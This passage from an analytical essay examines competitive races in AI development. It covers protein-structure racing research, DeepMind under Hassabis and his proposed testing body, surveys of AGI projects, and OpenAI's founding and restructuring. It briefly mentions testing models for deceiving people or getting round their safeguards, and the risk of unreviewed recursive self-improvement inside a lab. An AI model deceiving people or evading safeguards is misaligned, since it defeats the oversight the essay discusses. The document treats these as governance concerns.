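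The stopping formula shows why this matters. Except for the two ways of splitting credit, the numbers in the following illustration are invented. They assume that quality after m years is 1 − e^(−m), that each year of delay reduces value by 5%, and that there is a 50% chance of a rival, who may have started up to a year earlier or later.

| Credit for first and second | Time spent | Quality reached |
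|---|---|---|
| Equal, or no rival | 3.0 years | 95% |
| 56–44, as measured | 2.3 years | 90% |
| 71–29, as scientists expect | 1.7 years | 82% |

In this example, the false belief does more damage than the real difference in credit. American physicists in 1942 also hurried because they overestimated a rival, though they had far better reasons to play safe.

Hill and Stein also looked at 1,778 teams that learned, while still working on their structure, that they had lost. These teams took 1.4 years longer than teams that lost after depositing, even though the penalty grows with the delay. They solved more structures for the same paper and wrote more about how the protein worked. Some may have slowed because they were discouraged, and teams that gave up entirely are not in the data. But many evidently had more to learn about their protein, and learned it only once they could no longer be first.

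### Repairing rushed work

Hill and Stein found that later teams made up about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing, judging by the best structure anyone eventually deposited for each protein. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average.

Improving on a rushed structure takes a lot of work because a new team usually has to grow new crystals and start again. Suppose a team working carefully could reach a resolution of 2.5 ångströms in a year, but it rushes and publishes at 3.0 after six months. If another team then spends a full year reaching 2.5, the field has spent a year and a half on a year's work and gets the better structure six months later than it could have.

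Hill and Stein estimate that such repetition has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The low figure counts only the 18,963 repeats that fully improved on the original structure, and assumes each cost $80,000 to solve. The high figure counts all 54,816 repeats at $160,000 each. The higher end seems doubtful, because it includes repeats that were no better than the first attempt, and scientists may solve a protein again for reasons unrelated to quality. Even the low figure exceeds the cost of the American structural genomics programme, which was nearly $1 billion over 15 years.

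In the field's early days, crystallographers could avoid this by announcing that they had crystallised a protein, and other teams usually left them to solve the structure. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer, and scientists now keep their projects secret. Some journals have since tried to reduce the penalty for coming second by promising to consider papers that a rival has just beaten to publication. *Race to the bottom*, a 2021 SIEPR policy brief, also suggested more public funding for collaborative projects in which the whole group shares the credit.

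They do not claim that less competition would make science better overall. Racing may make people work harder and publish sooner, and their study measures only one of its harms.

### How far this applies to AI

Hill and Stein give three conditions for their result to hold in another field. Researchers must agree on which projects are important, coming second must carry a real penalty, and quality must come more from steady work than from sudden breakthroughs. AI meets the first condition fairly well, since frontier developers compete on many of the same tests and for the same customers. The second is less certain, because leads have been short and followers have earned large revenues. But the biologists' behaviour suggests that an exaggerated fear of coming second could be enough. The third condition fits routine safety testing, where testers find more faults if they have another month. It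 fits less well if making a model safe depends on an idea nobody has had yet, because extra months might achieve little.

Biologists who wanted credit finished a few months early and produced somewhat poorer structures, most of which were still useful. This is evidence that racing for credit leads careful professionals to cut corners, but not that it makes them reckless. AI companies have money and power at stake as well as credit, so their incentive to hurry is probably stronger.

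The greatest difference between protein research and AI development is how far mistakes can be corrected. Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, a law professor who reviewed an early draft of the study for Jotwell, asked how easily others can build on incomplete work. If an ornithologist publishes half a survey of birds, someone else can add the other half, so early publication does little harm. A poor protein structure is worse because another team has to start again, but that costs only roughly $120,000. A company can also correct many faults in an AI model by retraining or withdrawing it. But it cannot undo an attack already carried out with the model, and a large enough disaster might leave nobody to correct the mistake. The billions spent on repeating protein structures are therefore a poor basis for estimating how much harm a rushed AI system might do.

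This difference could make AI developers more careful than biologists, who may have rushed partly because they knew others could fix their mistakes. But biologists publish their structures under their own names, and anyone can look up the quality scores. Those scores did not stop the rushing, but they did let later teams see which structures needed replacing. AI has no equally objective score for safety, so a developer that skips some safety tests may look as careful as one that runs them all.

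## DeepMind and other projects with scientific aims

DeepMind trained AlphaFold, its protein-folding AI, on the archive that Hill and Stein used to study races between biologists. The company's own history is a test of whether a laboratory with scientific aims races less. Demis Hassabis, who considers himself a scientist first, co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and ran it until August 2026. For about twelve years it had no rival it took very seriously, and it worked mostly on games and scientific problems. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, and DeepMind entered a commercial race with Hassabis still in charge. Comparing the two periods helps separate the effect of his motives from that of competition.

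### What Hassabis wants

Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, spent nearly four years on *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind, and interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours. He concludes that Hassabis's goal "is scientific enlightenment, not money or power", as quoted in the Council's *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. Hassabis told him that the true reason to build AI was to get closer to whatever intelligence may have designed the world.

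There is fairly good evidence that Hassabis has put other aims ahead of money. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, Mallaby recounted that Hassabis wrote the software for a best-selling computer game at about sixteen. His employer offered him more than a million dollars in today's money to stay, but he turned it down to study computer science at Cambridge. He later sold DeepMind to Google, although Facebook had offered more.

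Power is harder to rule out as a motive. Mallaby's book also describes Hassabis's strong identification with Ender Wiggin, the gifted boy in the novel *Ender's Game* whom the military trains to win a war against aliens. One reviewer sees a tension between that identification and Hassabis's wish to be a pure scientist. The reviewer argues that playing the pivotal role in the arrival of AGI is a full-time job, and that Hassabis is making a mistake by trying to do both.

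That objection is about divided effort, but the wish for the pivotal role also matters in a race. Someone who wants the outcome to depend on him loses that role if a rival gets there first, even if he would have used it only for good. In the race model, his wish not to lose to a rival counts as enmity, even though it doesn't come from greed.

Hassabis's scientific motive seems to include both curiosity and the priority motive, wanting to discover things first. In a dialogue with Manyika about AI and science, he begins with a desire to understand the world, then says that nothing is more thrilling than discovering something "for the very first time". Three people familiar with the effort told Reuters that he made winning a Nobel Prize a business objective for DeepMind, according to The Indian Express' *Google AI chief Demis Hassabis becomes Alphabet chief scientist in leadership shakeup*.

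Mallaby is convinced that Hassabis sincerely cares about safety. As a check on his own judgment, he tells a story about a children's birthday party where a friend with no technical background advised Hassabis on how to build AI. Hassabis told the friend that it was a very good idea. The story suggests that Hassabis is polite, but it is weaker evidence of how he would behave in a race.

### Selling to Google, and trying to get out

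DeepMind's first large investor, Peter Thiel, paid $2 million for half the company in 2010. His partners lost patience because it had no product, and the research needed far more computing power than a start-up could buy. Google bought DeepMind in early 2014 for about $650 million. Elon Musk had also tried to buy it, but Hassabis pointed out that Musk had no serious computing power at the time.

Mallaby considers the sale a success for Hassabis, since Google went on to spend nearly a billion dollars a year on his research. In exchange, Hassabis gave up control, though he tried in advance to limit how much he would lose. The founders asked Google to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use and to set up a board to oversee the ethics and safety of its AI.

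Neither condition held up well. DeepMind's safety board met at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended. Both men soon backed OpenAI, a new rival to Google. According to Mallaby's book, Hassabis felt they had listened to DeepMind's plans in order to compete with it. In February 2025, Google dropped a public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI and said democracies should lead AI development.

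DeepMind's founders also spent years trying to win legal independence from Google, so that no single company would control AGI. Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder, pushed hardest for outside oversight. Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing. Mallaby wrote a chapter about these attempts and says Hassabis did not like it.

DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before the sale to Google, when two other billionaires wanted the company. Afterwards they could threaten to leave, but they would have lost access to Google's computers. Even a laboratory that seeks knowledge rather than profit needs a lot of money for its research, and whoever provides it may have other aims.

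### AlphaFold: what a scientist did with a lead

DeepMind turned to predicting the shapes of proteins in 2016, after its Go-playing program had beaten one of the world's best players. Within two years it had the best system in the world. The head of the team wanted to declare success and move on, but Hassabis refused because the predictions were not yet accurate enough to help design medicines. The head of the team replied that such accuracy was impossible.

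Hassabis decided whether to continue the project by sitting in on the scientists' meetings to hear how freely they came up with new things to try. They still had plenty of ideas, so he kept it going under a new team leader. By 2020 the team had succeeded. Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the work, shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

DeepMind had already beaten everyone, but it spent two more years on quality. This looks like the reverse of what Hill and Stein found among biologists, who rushed their most important structures and left others to improve them. Hassabis had shown the same preference much earlier at Elixir, the games company he started after university. According to Mallaby, he ruined it by demanding more ambitious technology than his engineers could deliver.

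However, DeepMind was well ahead by 2018, and in Hill and Stein's model even a scientist who wants only credit takes her time when she has no rival. Solving the problem properly also brought a larger reward than being the best of several teams that had not solved it. AlphaFold therefore shows that Hassabis used a comfortable lead to do better work, but not what he would have done if another team had been three months behind.

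### From ChatGPT to "war"

Until the end of 2022, Mallaby says, DeepMind was well ahead of OpenAI and not very worried about it. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but did not offer it freely to the public. Jeff Dean, who led Google's own AI research, told staff that December that the company had to be more conservative than a start-up because mistakes would do more damage to its reputation.

Scientific caution was not the only possible reason for this delay. A chatbot that answered questions directly might take business from Google's search engine, and false answers could embarrass a company that people relied on for facts. Hassabis and his colleagues at DeepMind also had a scientific prejudice against OpenAI's approach, which they looked down on as brute-force engineering, and around 2019 they underestimated how much language models would improve simply from being larger. Oppenheimer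 thought an elegant design could draw scientists into a race. If he was right, distaste for an inelegant method may also keep them out, but only until the method succeeds.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. When Mallaby visited soon afterwards, Hassabis said "this is war" and complained that OpenAI had parked its tanks on DeepMind's front lawn. Google announced its own public chatbot, Bard, the following February. In April its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the research unit in California that Dean had co-founded, and put Hassabis in charge.

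The two laboratories were eight time zones apart and had competed with each other for years before Google merged them to catch up with OpenAI. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, merging two teams usually lowers the risk, but the combined laboratory raced harder than either had before. Mallaby says it overtook OpenAI within two and a half years. Reuters reports more cautiously that the industry widely saw Gemini 3, which Google released in November 2025, as closing the gap.

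Hassabis's beliefs about knowledge, health and safety do not seem to have changed in the winter of 2022, yet DeepMind's behaviour changed within months. The most likely cause is the competition, which had become close and public. This comparison is stronger than most evidence about motives because it follows the same person, but the choice was not his alone. Pichai decided to merge the laboratories, and Google's interest in defending its search business would have pushed any head of DeepMind in the same direction. Hassabis might have moved more slowly on his own, although his talk of war suggests that he needed little pressure.

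By then, scientific curiosity also gave DeepMind a reason to stay in the race. Google was paying for its research, and DeepMind would have found it hard to ask for billions to study biology if it could not produce a competitive chatbot.

### From one team to a standards body

At first, Hassabis hoped that there would be no race. According to Mallaby's book, he imagined a small group of elite scientists working on safe superintelligence in seclusion, as in the Manhattan Project's secret town in New Mexico. He liked to point out that DeepMind's first office was near the London street crossing where Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A single team could avoid a race only if everyone else trusted the people in it, and Musk's distrust led to the creation of OpenAI.

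Later, Hassabis often said he would like an international research centre, modelled on the particle physics laboratory CERN, to take the last steps towards AGI. Scientists from many countries would work together and share the results. The arrangement would end the race, at least for the most dangerous stage, but companies would have to hand over their most valuable work just before they could profit from it.

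Hassabis's proposal of July 2026 would leave the companies in competition and test what they make. He writes in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AI developers are "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" and are not giving themselves enough time to make AGI safe. A month earlier, in a conversation reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said he was worried about a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories. According to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026), he had been preparing the plan for months and published it because of concern about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

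Under Hassabis's plan, the United States would set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The industry would provide most of the funding, and the government would oversee the body. The body would choose tests, and any model that scored high enough would count as a frontier model. Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Testers would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get round its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown, an idea that Hassabis and his rivals endorsed in September.

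If every developer waits 30 days, none loses its place in the race. But during the voluntary stage, a developer that refuses can gain up to a month on those that agree. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, accepted the practical case for starting voluntarily but called for a precise plan to make the rules mandatory.

Hassabis expects developers to want the label of frontier laboratory, because being tested would show that a company mattered. He called this "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The idea is clever because the wish for recognition, which made biologists hurry, would lead companies to accept inspection. But a company can earn the label only by building a model powerful enough to need testing, so the label might give some companies another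 reason to race.

Rivals praised the plan. Sam Altman of OpenAI called it thoughtful, and so did Musk. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Hassabis had consulted nearly every major laboratory before publishing it, which helps explain their praise. Companies may also prefer this arrangement to a government agency that could refuse them a licence.

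FINRA's record is a reason for doubt. Kahn reports that critics, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, accuse it of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it. In the first year after it gained the power to label high-risk firms as restricted, it labelled none, although a consultancy counted at least 13 that deserved it. An AI standards body would depend even more on the companies it tested, because there are few of them and they employ many of the people who understand the technology. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a board with a majority of independent members, which would help if the companies did not choose those members.

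The body would also not stop a country from building a dangerous model for its own military, as Kahn points out. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* questions why Chinese companies would submit to American testers, except to sell in the United States, and notes that China wants a global organisation open to all countries. A test before release would come too late for some risks inside the company. Recursive self-improvement would begin with a developer using a new model to speed up its own research, and the developer could do this for months before asking anyone to approve the model.

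### The scientist steps aside

On 5 August 2026, three weeks after publishing his proposal, Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind. He is now its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He also still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a colleague of 13 years, now runs Google DeepMind day to day and reports to Pichai.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Gemini 3.5 Pro, Google's next flagship model, had by then missed its planned June launch. Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, had gone to OpenAI, and John Jumper had gone to Anthropic. Kahn says that Google delayed the model because it did badly on some coding tests, so the delay is not evidence that a scientific laboratory takes more care over safety.

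Some evidence suggests that Hassabis slowed Google down commercially. Former colleagues told Reuters that he often put science ahead of making money, and that he worked against projects that might have brought in revenue or improved Google's position in the race. His allies inside the company denied that he had neglected the business. He may have turned down some of the former colleagues' own projects, which could have biased their accounts, but both sides describe someone whose main interest was not the product.

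In *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, Albergotti (2026) reports that two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking said he had not been forced out. They said he had found little satisfaction in being a technology executive and had been handing over his duties for at least a year. One Google executive told Albergotti that people there expected the change to speed up AI development. Managers at Google's cloud business, which sells access to Gemini, were also pleased and expected Kavukcuoglu to make the models more useful as products.

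*The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which contains messages from Pichai and Hassabis, shows how the company divided the work. Pichai wrote that Google had to keep moving fast and that Hassabis would give his full attention to shaping the future of AGI. Hassabis wrote that it was critical to get the next steps right and that Google had "all the ingredients to lead from here". In his July essay, he had written that the race left too little time, but he did not suggest that his own company slow down.

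By 18 November, Google DeepMind had released four Gemini models in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis. The new leadership was only partly responsible. Hassabis had already mentioned Gemini 4 in his August message, so he must have overseen much of the work. Still, if a scientist who heads a laboratory does race less, the company that owns it can put someone else in charge of racing, and the scientist may welcome that.

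### Counting the projects in 2017 and 2020

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research group, twice tried to identify every project in the world that was working towards AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45, and *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72. The researchers asked about goals partly because of what Armstrong and colleagues had found about enmity.

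The researchers read each project's publications and website, along with press reports, and sorted the projects' goals into categories. They called a goal humanitarian if the project's members said they were building AGI to benefit humanity as a whole, for example by ending poverty or disease. They called it intellectual if the members wanted AGI as an achievement in itself or as a tool for gaining knowledge. The other categories were profit, animal welfare, the good of ecosystems, and transhumanism, which here meant benefiting advanced biological or mechanical beings. A project could have more than one goal.

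The researchers identified a project's goals only from explicit statements by its own members, ignoring the context and anything a parent company said. If a company promised to cure diseases and never mentioned money, they recorded a humanitarian goal and no profit goal, no matter how much its investors expected to earn.

The researchers classed a project's approach to safety as "active" if it made dedicated efforts to deal with the dangers of AGI, "moderate" if it only acknowledged them, "dismissive" if it argued that the concerns were mistaken, and "unspecified" otherwise. When a project fitted two descriptions, they used the more favourable one, so a team that worked on one danger and ridiculed another still counted as active.

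Both surveys found a cluster of academic projects that sought knowledge and were not active on safety, and a cluster of companies that stated humanitarian goals and were active on safety. The 2020 survey also found a third cluster, mostly small companies with various goals that did nothing visible about safety. In the whole field, more than half of the projects stated humanitarian goals, and most were not active on safety.

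This is the opposite of what the race model seems to predict. Curiosity keeps enmity low, which removes one reason for cutting corners, so the academics should have been the most careful. But the model assumes that every team knows how dangerous its work is, and many of the academics probably thought that AGI was far away or harmless. Researchers who see no danger take no precautions, even without a rival, and curiosity does not give them a reason to look for hazards.

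Resources may also explain part of the difference. DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the four largest projects in 2020, could afford to employ safety researchers. A professor with three students usually could not, and she may not have needed any if her program was far from general intelligence.

The link between humanitarian goals and safety work may also be weaker than it looks, because the evidence for both came from what the projects published about themselves. A company with good public relations would tend to score well on both. Fitzgerald and colleagues warn that many companies may have wanted profit without saying so.

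Nor did the field grow from 45 projects to 72 in three years. In 2020 the researchers also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and they took suggestions from readers. With the old methods they would have found 13 new projects instead of 39. Added to the 33 survivors from the first survey, that makes 46, almost the same number as before. They then used the new results to correct the picture for 2017:

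| Type of institution | 2017, as first surveyed | 2017, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Companies listed on a stock exchange | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Academic institutions | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Nonprofits | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Governments | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| No institution | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| All projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |

The columns add up to slightly more than the totals because a few projects belonged to two types of institution. Private companies already outnumbered academic projects in the first survey, though it gave the impression that AGI was mainly an academic pursuit. The real change between 2017 and 2020 was therefore smaller than it appeared. Several academic projects ended because their leaders retired or moved to other work, and a few more companies appeared.

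### What has changed since the surveys

These surveys are now out of date, and they were done before Anthropic existed. They left out projects that worked only on deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, unless the project said it was trying to build AGI. This was reasonable, because there were far too many deep-learning projects to examine one by one, and experts disagreed about whether the method could lead to AGI. But the surveys therefore omitted much of the research that produced the present race.

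Relations between the projects were also friendlier in 2020. DeepMind and OpenAI were still working together on safety research, and Fitzgerald and colleagues took such links as a sign that the field was at least partly a community with common goals. Little more than two years later, Hassabis was describing the competition in military terms, with talk of tanks.

The academic cluster still exists, but it no longer competes at the frontier, where a developer needs billions of dollars' worth of chips. Scientists who want to work at the frontier have to join a company or find one to fund them. On the day Hassabis changed jobs, Jeff Dean left Google to start Discovery Loop with three well-known colleagues. It is a public benefit corporation, so its legal purpose includes some public good as well as profit. Dean told The New York Times that being outside a public company would give the team more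 freedom to make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest.

Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its computing power, so the new laboratory depends on Google much as DeepMind did in 2014. It aims to automate research in science, engineering and machine learning. If it succeeds with machine learning, people who left a company in the AI race because they wanted to make discoveries will have helped bring about recursive self-improvement.

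## OpenAI: founded so that someone other than Google would be first

OpenAI began as a plan to beat Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn start-up-like pay if it worked.

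The email became public because Musk later sued Altman and OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects it with many others. These messages are better evidence of motive than the recollections of the atomic scientists, because the founders wrote them before they knew how things would turn out. But the two sides in the lawsuit selected them, and some passages are blacked out. Altman was also trying to recruit Musk, who was afraid of DeepMind, so he may have chosen the argument most likely to persuade him.

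The founders thought carefully about motives. In June 2015 Altman proposed that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, should decide how to use the technology when it was not obvious what would be good for the world. He wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement" and the researchers' financial rewards not to depend on what they built.

They seem to have thought less about the competition they would start. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, hoped OpenAI could enter the field as a neutral group and turn the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any one company. But on 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone on the team a large counteroffer. The next day, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000. By February, Musk was writing that OpenAI had to hire the best people in the world or "get whipped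 by Deepmind".

### Could anyone have stopped AI?

The case for founding OpenAI combines two of the usual justifications for racing, "it will happen anyway" and "better us than them". It has three premises:

1. Somebody will build advanced AI, whatever anyone else does.
2. The current leader cannot be trusted with it.
3. A competitor with better motives therefore makes the world safer by trying to get there first.

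In his email, Altman gave no reasons for the first premise. It is plausible over the long run, but the argument needs a stronger claim, that AI would have arrived about as soon without OpenAI. If a new competitor brings AI forward by several years, safety researchers have that much less time to work before it arrives.

The founders' later emails suggest that delay might have been possible. In the summer of 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research leader, explained that universities could no longer keep up with companies, because the cluster of computers needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger. In December 2018 Musk wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed billions a year. If only a few organisations could afford to compete, only those few would have had to agree to go slowly.

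Within two years of OpenAI's launch, its founders had a second rival, China, to justify going faster. In July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about Beijing's ambitions in AI and warned that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. Brockman replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit company in 2018 and later a government project.

OpenAI's founders also expected AGI to be easier to build than it has proved. Sutskever predicted in 2017 that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years and that AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware. Amazon alone invested five times that much in OpenAI in 2026. Musk thought it "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", which is how Compton had reasoned about German physicists in 1942. Unlike the German bomb programme, DeepMind was trying to build what its rivals feared, but it could still have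 been further from success than it looked.

### Who could be trusted with AGI?

Musk wrote in 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The released emails offer little evidence that Demis Hassabis held such a view. There was better reason to worry about Google, which owned DeepMind, since it later refused the lab legal independence and dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

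The founders soon had the same worry about each other. By the summer of 2017 they were negotiating over a for-profit company, and Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" of it. He expected this to change quickly, as the board grew to perhaps sixteen members and his share of the influence fell to about a quarter.

On 20 September Sutskever replied for himself and Brockman in an email titled "Honest Thoughts". He reminded Musk that they all feared Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and argued that it would therefore be a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI, but the negotiations had shown them that absolute control mattered a great deal to him.

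They had doubts about Altman too. They did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that they had let the prospect of financial returns drive their own decisions. Nine minutes later, Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. He left the board in February 2018.

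This exchange damages the founding argument more than any outside criticism, because people who had joined forces to keep AGI out of the wrong hands could not agree that any one of them could be trusted with it. Sutskever and Brockman's answer was a structure that nobody could dominate. That is reasonable, but it makes the third premise depend on whether the structure survives the pressure of the race.

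### What a new competitor has to outweigh

Even a well-motivated newcomer gives the leader a reason to hurry. A small extension of Armstrong and colleagues' race model can show how much good the newcomer must do to make up for this. Neither they nor OpenAI's founders proposed this extension.

Let a disaster be worth 0 to the world and a safe success by the newcomer be worth 1. A safe success by the leader is worth v, which is less than 1 because the leader might abuse its power. With no rival, the leader in this model takes every precaution, so the outcome is worth v. If the newcomer joins, it wins with probability p, and the winner's safety level, whoever it is, falls to s. The outcome is then worth

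s[p + (1 − p)v].

Joining makes the world better off only if this is greater than v, which means that

v < sp / [1 − s(1 − p)].

The table shows how low v must be.

| Safety during the race (s) | Newcomer wins half the time | Newcomer wins one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | below 0.82 | below 0.47 |
| 0.5 | below 0.33 | below 0.09 |

If the race cuts safety to 0.5, a newcomer with an even chance of winning does good only if the leader's success would be less than a third as valuable as its own, and a newcomer that cannot win does only harm. In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run AI at Tesla, warned Musk that a lab that published its research but could not compete might be making things worse, since Google could copy everything. That December, Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant at 0% unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. Both men took this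 as a reason to find more money. Karpathy suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would serve as OpenAI's "cash cow".

The calculation underestimates the risk from the leader if a company without rivals would be careless anyway. It also leaves out a benefit the founders hoped for. Brockman told a fact-checker in 2016 that many agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check. That might work against a would-be dictator, but it does not prevent accidents, which become more likely when more organisations run systems that can cause them.

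Anyone who distrusts OpenAI can also use its founding argument to justify competing with it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Musk launched xAI in 2023. By then, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT had brought Google fully into the race. The founders had worried in 2015 about one company leading, but by 2026 at least four, including OpenAI, were competing at the frontier.

### The promise to stop competing

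Some of the founders saw the danger of a close race. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He wanted OpenAI to tell people that it would not destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". He summed up this outlook with the Cold War slogan "better red than dead", which corresponds to an enmity below 1 in the race model.

In April 2018 OpenAI turned this outlook into a promise in its Charter, the public statement of its principles. OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

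A promise of this kind could do a lot of good if the leader believes it. In the race model, a follower that would rather help the leader than overtake it has an enmity of 0, so the leader can take every precaution. But OpenAI left itself to judge whether a rival shares its values, cares enough about safety and is close enough to AGI, which makes the promise harder to believe.

The promise is also in tension with another principle in the Charter, that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough. A company that stays at the cutting edge will rarely be far enough behind to have to stop. The promise's wording also suits a race with one clear leader, and there was none in 2026.

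Microsoft may have weakened the promise as early as 2019, when it invested in OpenAI. Tech Brew, describing notes kept by Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, reports that the promise was his main safety demand for the deal, and that as the deal closed he found Microsoft had received a veto over any such merger. The account is second-hand, and Amodei went on to lead a rival company. If it is accurate, OpenAI could have kept its promise only with the consent of an investor that stood to lose from it.

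There is no public record of OpenAI invoking the promise, and it is less clear whether the promise still applies. In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, Altman (2026) gave a new list of five principles that does not include it. He wrote instead that OpenAI would probably have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" at times to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, with the promise unchanged.

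The new wording is broader in one way, because it could apply when OpenAI is ahead. It is also much vaguer, with no trigger and no commitment to stop competing. Altman promised in the same document to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not explain this change.

### How money changed the structure

OpenAI's founders had announced a company free of any obligation to make money. They changed this because they thought they could not otherwise keep up with Google. Brockman reported on a conversation in July 2017 in which Musk said a nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be. Brockman added that he and Sutskever agreed. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* similarly says that the founders agreed on a for-profit company, and that the talks failed because the others refused to give Musk full control. OpenAI wrote this as a defendant, but the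 emails largely support it.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that would belong to the nonprofit, whose board stayed in charge. A draft of the announcement repeated that OpenAI was willing to merge with a like-minded organisation to avoid a race, even if its investors got nothing. Altman told Musk that all the investors understood they "should never expect a profit".

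At first OpenAI also tried to avoid selling products. In July 2019 it explained that building a product would mean "changing our focus", so it would license some of its technology to Microsoft instead (Willison, 2026). Under the agreement, Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse if OpenAI achieved AGI. Three years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the products that followed became its main business. The AGI provision appears to have ended on 27 April 2026, the day after Altman published his new principles.

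In its 2023 strategy statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI said it had the right incentives because its Charter promised to assist others and because it capped returns. The cap, it said, meant that it would not be tempted to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophic. In 2025 OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation and replaced capped returns with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received a stake worth $130 billion at the time, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). Gioino's *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026) reports that OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. This deletion matters less than the end of the cap, because the Charter still describes the aim as "safe and beneficial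 AGI".

Musk had sued in March 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity". He asked the court to award up to $150 billion, remove Altman and undo the restructuring. On 18 May 2026, after a trial of about three weeks, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the claims as "untimely", according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. SFist reported that an antitrust part of the case remained unresolved.

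Musk said he would appeal and complained, correctly, that the court had never ruled on the merits. The jury found only that the time limits for his claims had run out. These were three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, as The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains. The verdict therefore does not settle whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. Musk was not disinterested either, since he owned a competitor and had once wanted to control the for-profit company himself.

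Most of OpenAI's important steps towards profit began as ways to pay for the race, and the founders' private messages do not support the simpler explanation that greed replaced idealism. Altman told Musk in 2022 that he owned no shares in OpenAI and had seen no alternative to changing its structure, given how much capital it needed. But investors expect something in return, and each step made it harder for OpenAI to stop.

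### When a rival is less careful

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tests for severe dangers and what safeguards a dangerous model needs. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

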